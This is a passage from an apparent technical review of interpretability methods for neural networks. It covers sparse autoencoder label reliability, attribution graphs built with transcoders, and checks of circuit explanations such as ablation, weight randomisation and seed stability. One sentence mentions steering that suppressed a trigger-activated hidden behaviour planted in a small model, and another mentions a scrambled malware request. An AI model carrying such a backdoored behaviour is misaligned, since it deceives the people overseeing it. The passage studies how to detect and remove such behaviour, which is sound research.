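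Average scores are also repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, and the average varied by only about 0.5%. Scores for single latents are much less stable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means perfect repeatability, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. For detection, the most stable of their four measures, the results were:

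| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random sample of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The ten latents with the highest detection scores on one random sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Some of the instability across collections may reflect real differences between them, since a latent can be specific to computer code. Agreement can also be low if most latents are about equally easy to label, because small errors then decide the order. Either way, an analyst should not select a few latents because they have high label scores on a single sample.

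A label can also predict a latent's activations well without distinguishing that latent from others. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five latents with different coffee-related labels on words chosen to fit each label. If the labels were specific, each latent should have responded most strongly to the words for its own label, but all five responded to every group of words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that, in several settings, latents from language models with random weights received average label scores similar to those from trained models. A high score therefore does not show that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

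Newer methods generate text directly from an activation or a direction, without collecting examples first. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about letters that stopped coming after a telegram. The sentence never mentions war, but the method's output named war in all eight attempts, compared with three of eight for an earlier method called NLA. The researchers chose this example by hand, so it does not show how often the method succeeds. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), NLA's explanations contain invented claims, and further training does not reduce the rate. Their broad themes are more reliable than their specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring positions in the text are more reliable than those that appear once.

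Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label by the difficulty of the tests it has passed. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples. It has moderate support if it predicts which new texts will activate the latent and which will not. Stronger support requires counterexamples and near misses that separate the latent from similar ones. The five coffee latents failed this last test.

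For images, one such test is to remove the named concept and leave the rest of the scene. *LINE* (2026) does this with an image generator. Removing the volcano from photographs reduced the activation of a neuron labeled "volcano" almost to zero. This is good evidence about what activates the neuron, but finding out what the classifier uses it for still requires measuring its relevance to particular classes or intervening on it.

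## Linking hidden units across layers into a graph

An attribution graph shows how hidden units affect one another, which their individual scores and labels do not. Its nodes are hidden units at several layers, and each edge is an earlier unit's attribution score when a later unit is the explanation target. For example, a language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may contain an active unit labelled "Texas". The graph's edges show whether the word "Dallas" activated this unit and through which later units it led to "Austin". Tracing the edges back from the output gives a sequence of intermediate steps.

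### The weight of an edge

Suppose that two neighbouring layers of a language model each have an SAE. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the weights of all the edges between their latents as one matrix:

$$W = EJD$$

- $D$ is the decoder of the earlier SAE. Its column for a latent is the direction in which the residual stream moves when that latent's activation rises.
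- $J$ is the Jacobian of the model's layer between the two SAEs. It converts a small change in the residual stream before the layer into the resulting change after it.
- $E$ is the encoder of the later SAE. Its row for a latent converts that change into a change in the latent's score, which the SAE uses to decide whether the latent is active.

The entry $W_{ji}$ is the rate at which the score of later latent $j$ changes with the activation of earlier latent $i$. Multiplying $W_{ji}$ by latent $i$'s activation gives the attribution score of the edge from $i$ to $j$. This is gradient times input with latent $j$ as the target.

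In a stream with two coordinates, let the earlier latent have the direction (1, 0), and let the later latent read only the second coordinate, so its encoder row is (0, 1). The layer between them adds twice the first coordinate to the second. Then

$$W_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = 2$$

If the earlier latent has an activation of 3, the edge's score is 6. The two latents have perpendicular directions, so comparing the directions alone would have missed the connection.

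A real layer's Jacobian changes with the input and, like any gradient, can poorly predict the effects of large input changes. Much of a layer's nonlinearity comes from its MLP, and the best-known attribution graphs avoid this nonlinearity by replacing the MLPs.

### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses only a few active latents to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, rather than to reconstruct the vector it receives. Edges can then run from latent to latent without passing through the MLP's own neurons.

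Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in its current form. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

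Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the latents' activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output.

Letting each latent write to many layers shortens the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents at the first layer. But the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the merged graph hides this. If the original model also reinforces them this way, the shorter graph misrepresents the model.

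A model with all its MLPs replaced by transcoders is not accurate enough to study directly. Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer research model on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest tokens, and the largest transcoder reproduced the original's most likely next token on only 50% of them. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, adding the transcoder's errors on that prompt back as constants and holding the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The local model's outputs then match the original's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the errors would be different for any other.

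The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^\top J_{\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

where $d_s^\ell$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. These are the same three factors as before, added up over the layers to which $s$ writes. For ordinary transcoders the sum has a single term, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that reads both images and text.

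The Jacobian treats the MLP outputs as constants, so a change can travel only through the residual stream and the fixed attention weights. Each edge therefore measures a direct effect, and an effect that passes through a third latent appears as a path of two edges. The attribution is complete at every node because the edges into each latent sum exactly to its score before the threshold.

The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it stops there.

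### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an output receives 4 from a latent and −1 directly from a prompt token. Their shares, based on absolute values, are 0.8 and 0.2. The latent receives 3 from the same token and 1 from an error node, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The token's influence on the output is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the error node's is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The token's negative direct effect adds to its influence, so pruning keeps strong connections whether they support or oppose the output.

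The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

One of the test prompts asks the model to finish the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". The table shows how the graph shrinks as the threshold falls. The last column is a score for how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that are still in the graph and are not errors:

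| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Input accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to take in at a glance thus leaves out about two fifths of the input to its important nodes.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. For one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The model could have recalled the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

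The researchers read the latents' activating examples and grouped latents with related meanings by hand. Two main paths led to the answer. Latents for Dallas promoted latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" promoted a group that makes the model say the name of a capital. Both paths led to a group that promotes the word "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

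These paths describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in the original model by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the groups after it but barely affected the "say a capital" group. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which produced a similar graph with a group for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. The memorised shortcut cannot explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

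Some of the agreement between the tests and the graph is built into the method. The researchers set latents to a negative multiple of their normal activation, because setting them to zero often changed too little. They also held the attention weights fixed and overwrote the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. With this setup, the direct effect of one group on the next is almost certain to match the graph. The real evidence is the effects further along, especially the change in the answer. However, the researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

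Anthropic released software for building such graphs in open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and other researchers have found the same steps in other models. *ADAG* (2026) traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93%, as if it had stopped after the first step. The graph also contained many groups that had labels about other states and hardly affected the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) instead used a tool that reads words directly from the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B. "Texas" became readable at the last token three layers before "Austin", and replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" again produced "Sacramento".

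### Explaining where attention looks

With attention weights held fixed, the graph shows what information moves between positions in the text but not why the model moved it. For some prompts, that reason is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word.

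Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. Before the softmax, an attention head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual-stream vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$ with a fixed matrix between them. If SAEs write each vector as a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, f_j\, (d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

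Here $q$ is the position that attends and $k$ is the position it attends to. For each edge, the method also records how much of it passes through each head, so an analyst can see which heads need explaining.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied the name responded to a latent at the word "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that latent from those heads' attention scores, the model gave other typical aunt names instead.

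The researchers also used the method to study how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

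This explains a head's raw scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues also used SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, to keep the number of possible routes through the heads manageable. Their edges therefore pass through the MLPs again, and the attributions may hold only close to the original input.

Later work uses similar decompositions to change a model's behaviour. In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues divided attention into contributions from individual latents in a small story-writing model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Steering these contributions suppressed the behaviour completely, and in 20% of cases the model wrote exactly the text it would otherwise have written.

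### When the active latents change

A graph between SAEs can also mispredict how an intervention affects the next layer, even if the Jacobian is accurate. Predictions from the edges usually change the activations of latents that were already active and leave all others at zero. But many SAEs keep only the highest-scoring latents (the TopK rule), so a small change in the scores can replace one active latent with another.

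Li zeroed individual latents in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia language models. In 74% to 89% of cases, this changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected.

In a two-coordinate example, the residual stream is (3.0, 2.9), and the SAE has one latent for each coordinate but keeps only the larger activation. Its activations are (3.0, 0), and its error term is (0, 2.9). If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the first coordinate to 2.8, the SAE keeps the second latent instead, and its activations become (0, 2.9). The usual graph still keeps the first latent and predicts (2.8, 0).

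Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all latents, active or not, and then applies the TopK rule again. In the example, the predicted scores are 2.8 and 2.9, so the margin graph selects the second latent and predicts both activations correctly. Li proves that the margin graph is exact whenever the layer responds linearly to the intervention.

The error measure divides the size of the mistake by the size of the true change in activations, so predicting no change scores 1. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, zeroing a latent gave a median error of 0.739 with the usual graph and 0.121 with the margin graph. Most of the difference comes from the TopK rule. With ReLU SAEs, whose activations fall to zero gradually, the usual graph's error was only 0.075. Reducing a latent's activation by a tenth, a milder intervention than zeroing it, changed the TopK selection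 in only 19% to 25% of cases.

Li then wrote the predicted activations back into the model to test whether they predicted its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's average error in the difference between the two verbs' scores was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

Both results can be true because the residual stream is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error term. In the example, the reconstruction jumps from (3.0, 0) to (0, 2.9), while the error term jumps from (0, 2.9) to (2.8, 0). The jumps nearly cancel, and the stream itself moves by only 0.2. Li's test updated the activations but kept the old error term:

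| | Predicted activations | Old error term | Resulting stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual graph | (2.8, 0) | (0, 2.9) | (2.8, 2.9) |
| Margin graph | (0, 2.9) | (0, 2.9) | (0, 5.8) |
| True values | (0, 2.9) | – | (2.8, 2.9) |

The usual graph represents the residual stream correctly but not the activations, and the margin graph does the reverse. Real SAEs are less extreme, but in the five pairs, the latents that entered or left the selection typically accounted for a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the stream itself.

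The output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs, so the usual graph may not be better at predicting outputs in general. The selection changes matter most for predicting which latents an intervention will switch on or off, which rerunning the layer shows exactly. Rerunning the layer was also 3.5 times as fast as the margin graph for the 48 interventions Li timed on a data-centre processor. Li's comparison covers only TopK and ReLU, whereas Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, under which an activation also jumps when it crosses its threshold.

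### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribution graphs from computational graphs. A computational graph specifies the function at every node, which is enough to calculate the output from the input. An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced the next on one input, so calculating the output still requires the original model.

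Edge scores do not determine how a unit's activation will change when its inputs change. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 and incoming edges from $h_1$ and $h_2$ with scores of 3 and −1. These scores would be the same whether the unit computes $h_1 + h_2$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$. But if $h_1$ falls from 3 to 0, the activation becomes −1 with the plain sum and 0 with the ReLU. Anthropic's local replacement model contains the functions that its units compute, but it takes its attention weights and error terms from the original model's run on the same prompt.

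An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues shows how a small graph can look like a full explanation. They divide a model's weight matrices, including those for attention, into many simple pieces and compute attributions between the pieces. Given "The princess lost", their four-layer language model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that still produces "her" when all others are removed, and found a set of six. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. With these six pieces alone, the probability rises to 0.895.

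The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they do not suppress other paths that lead to different words. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination of other pieces to remove, wholly or partly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. It should have changed little if those pieces played no part. A graph optimised to withstand such removals needed 150 pieces, and the most damaging combination still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443.

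The six-piece graph therefore identifies a real route to the answer, but much more of the model is involved than it shows. The 150-piece graph is still an attribution graph, and Bushnaq and colleagues call their own explanations incomplete for that reason.

### What the extra detail costs

The Dallas graph led to a specific prediction about an intermediate step, and an experiment confirmed it. An input heatmap or a ranked list of units could not have produced that prediction. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

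Error nodes account for some of the failures. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Kamath and colleagues found latents that marked 1945 as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, but errors kept them from fully tracing how the model had recognised the answer.

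Long paths are less reliable than short ones. Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the original model and its local replacement, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further with every layer after that.

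Each graph also describes a single prompt, and sometimes much less. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators, where a graph explains one latent at one position and one generation step, not a whole image. Similar prompts can activate different latents even when the model does the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them.

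The graph also depends on the choice of dictionary. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one SAE pair's graph from another's. Using all of the second pair's latents recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights, but using only the active ones recovered 47%. Most of the missing part belonged to latents that had narrowly missed selection.

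Studying the transcoder's fixed weights avoids the dependence on a prompt, because they are the same for every input. Most of these weights are hard to interpret, since many large ones connect latents that are never active together. The weights are easier to interpret on narrow tasks such as two-digit addition. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most connections made sense. For example, latents for pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 promote sums ending in 5.

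*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) generates four or five variants of each prompt, with the same structure but different content, to find out which concepts each latent responds to. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* repeated the capital-city analysis on 100 questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. For 97 of the questions, its automatic procedure found a group of latents for the right state or country. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, even on questions the model had initially got wrong. These results are much better evidence than the Dallas graph alone that models use an intermediate step to answer such questions.

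## Checking whether the explanation holds

The capital-city experiments tested one explanation by changing the steps it proposed. The five checks below apply to any explanation in terms of hidden units, whether it is a ranked list, a set of labelled latents or a graph. The first tests whether the units matter at all, and the last tests whether a different explanation would do just as well.

### Removing the top-scored units

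The first check is to ablate the highest-scoring units together and measure how much worse the network performs on new inputs, since some units may have scored highly on the original inputs by luck. Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so the drop in performance should be compared with the drop from ablating an equally large random set of the same kind of units.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, researchers ran this check on five language models and six tasks, including two-digit addition, the names task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the units with integrated gradients or RelP and kept the top 10%. The units that appeared in at least half of these sets formed the task's circuit. The researchers then set the circuit's units to zero on 200 new prompts, and did the same with a random set containing as many attention heads and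 as many MLP modules. Their measure is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 68% without the random units and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.6. The averages over all tasks and models were:

| Hidden units | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
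| Attention heads and MLP modules | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar results.

A clearly positive value shows that the network depends more on something in the circuit than on random units, but not that every unit in the circuit matters, that the units' labels are right, or that the units do anything specific to the task.

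A value near zero is a failure, but it can have different causes. On true-or-false logic problems, one model's accuracy was close to guessing from the start, so ablation could not lower it much. On the names task, the same model's accuracy stayed at 100% after ablation of the 256 SAE latents shared by at least half of the prompts. But when the researchers ablated each prompt's own top latents, the correct name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The failure on this task came from combining the prompts into one circuit, which discarded important latents that had scored highly on individual prompts.

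### Randomising the weights

The second check replaces the network's weights with random numbers and repeats the whole procedure, including the training of any dictionary. If the explanation reflects what the network learned, it should change. A program that traced the outlines in a photograph could produce convincing heatmaps without using the classifier, but they would look the same for a random network.

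Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to SAE labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then used a language model to label 100 latents from each SAE and score the labels. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was clearer for the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

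The labels for the random networks may well have been accurate, because text contains many distinctive words and a random network can preserve enough of that structure for a latent to respond to one of them. But in deeper layers, the latents of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those of random models still responded to only one or a few.

An analyst can also randomise the dictionary and leave the network alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while holding the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move, but only to within a cosine of 0.8 of where they started. These handicapped SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

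| Test | Ordinary SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each of the handicapped SAEs could still learn whatever its designers had not fixed, so none was wholly random. Even a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, but it shows that high scores on these tests cannot establish that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

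Methods that search for directions by intervening on the network can also mislead. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in notes to a song he wrote in June 2026 about rival interpretability methods, warns that a powerful enough search will find a direction for almost any proposed variable, even in a random network. In his experience, directions found in random networks fail on new kinds of examples, so he recommends testing on examples unlike those used in the search.

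Passing the randomisation check shows that the explanation depends on the learned weights. An explanation can depend on them and still describe them wrongly.

### Repeating with another seed or dictionary

If an SAE latent would not appear under another random seed, an explanation that relies on it partly describes that SAE's training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds but otherwise identically, shared only 30% of their latents.

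Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. A latent was stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared other types of SAE:

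| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of SAE reconstructed the activations worst. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the main TopK SAE, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

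Allowing more active latents can make them much less stable across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (November 2026) trained three TopK SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m for each of three numbers of active latents. With 64 active latents, about 64% of the dictionary recurred in all three SAEs. The share was about 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, most latents hardly ever activated, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Both studies used the same training data in the same order for every seed, which probably makes the SAEs agree more.

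Unstable latents tend to matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The labels of unstable latents also referred more often to word fragments.

Many unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same region of the hidden space. Together they spanned a similar subspace in each SAE, although their individual directions differed. If a latent does not reappear in another SAE, an analyst can check whether its subspace does and, if so, attribute the output to the subspace instead.

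Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single one. Their classifier used six statistics, such as how often a latent is active, and reached an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how closely other latents' directions surround a latent's own. Crowded latents were more stable, which the researchers had not expected. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it reached only 0.772, even after the researchers rescaled the statistics to fit that model. These predictions can help an analyst choose which latents to avoid, but they do not replace training a second SAE when the whole explanation rests on one latent.

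Latents that recur across seeds can still miss many of the directions in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, so SAEs with different seeds could agree on those and all miss the rare ones.

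Stability checks reveal a problem that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but the labels could still score highly.

Even a stable dictionary may be less useful than a simpler tool. On AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, SAEs performed worse than simple baselines, and asking for a topic in the prompt worked better than any steering method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poorly chosen latents and labels were partly to blame. They picked latents whose activity matched the topic tags, such as "baseball", on posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Steering with these latents came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but trailed prompting.

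The comparison with LoRA probably overstates how well the SAEs perform. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different labels, and prompting also scored higher with the new labels. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. Their result shows that some SAE latents have the effects their labels suggest, but finding those latents requires labelled data.

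### Consistency and specificity

A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if those units matter less for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. It measures specificity by comparing the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

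Attention heads and MLP modules were consistent but not task-specific. The median overlap was 89% with integrated gradients and 78% with RelP. But with integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units, 14 of them MLP modules, belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, so calling them an "addition circuit" would be misleading.

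Neurons showed the reverse pattern. The median overlap was 4% to 5%, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

SAE latents might have achieved both, since their purpose is to isolate single concepts that could recur. The researchers tested this in Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each layer. With integrated gradients, the results were:

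| | Heads and MLP modules | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between a prompt's circuit and the task's | 91–100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit, as a share of intact accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The latents behaved much like neurons. Most of their advantage in consistency came from addition, where the overlap was 41%, compared with 4% for neurons. Dictionaries four times as large did not raise the overlap on the three tasks the researchers rechecked. The latents did make the circuits smaller, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242, so an analyst has much less to read.

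An explanation with low consistency covers individual prompts and should not be named after the task. Low specificity is harder to judge. The researchers point out that a model may reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks, which could help it generalise. Those parts may deserve study, but deleting them to remove one ability will probably damage others.

A circuit could pass both tests by recognising a task's format. Most of the six tasks had their own style of prompt, so units that detect that style could recur within a task but not appear in the others. Rewording the prompts would help rule this out. The study covers only short-answer tasks and models with up to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may use more consistent and specific circuits.

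### Looking for a rival explanation

The last check is to search for a different explanation that passes the same tests. Changing the attribution method is an easy way to start. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, neuron circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had almost the same average necessity, 0.49 and 0.50, but of all the neurons in either circuit for a task, only 16% were in both.

Very small networks allow a complete search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A smaller network than theirs is enough to show how one calculation can have two readings:

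$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose we count h1 as "on" whenever it is positive and h2 as "on" only when it reaches 3. Then h1 computes OR, h2 computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. If we instead count h1 as "on" only at 2 and h2 as "on" whenever it is positive, then h1 computes AND and h2 computes OR. Both readings fit every activation and every output, but they give the two units opposite roles.

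Méloux and colleagues found such ambiguity on a much larger scale in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly, and on average each circuit had 536 valid readings as a combination of logic gates.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Each candidate had to predict the output correctly after patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

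The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

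These counts overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because circuits that differ by only one connection are counted separately. They also omit some explanations, such as circuit readings that assign one logic gate to several neurons. Nobody can run a complete search on a large language model, and a model that performs many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

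### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Networks A and B from the second section have identical input maps, but we can tell them apart by their hidden units. The XOR results do not undermine this use of hidden units, because recording activations can still rule out explanations that fit the output score equally well. However, looking inside a network does not guarantee a single explanation, since even someone who knows every weight may have several ways to divide the calculation into steps.

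One response is to require that an explanation also predict the network's output when hidden units are patched. This test rules out one of the two readings of the small XOR network. Suppose both inputs are 0, but h2 is replaced with 3, its value when both inputs are 1. The output falls to −6, which counts as 0. The first reading predicts this correctly because it takes h2 to be AND, so the patch turns AND on while OR stays off. The second reading takes h2 to be OR and wrongly predicts 1. The first reading also predicts every other patch of these two units correctly, if outputs above one half count as 1.

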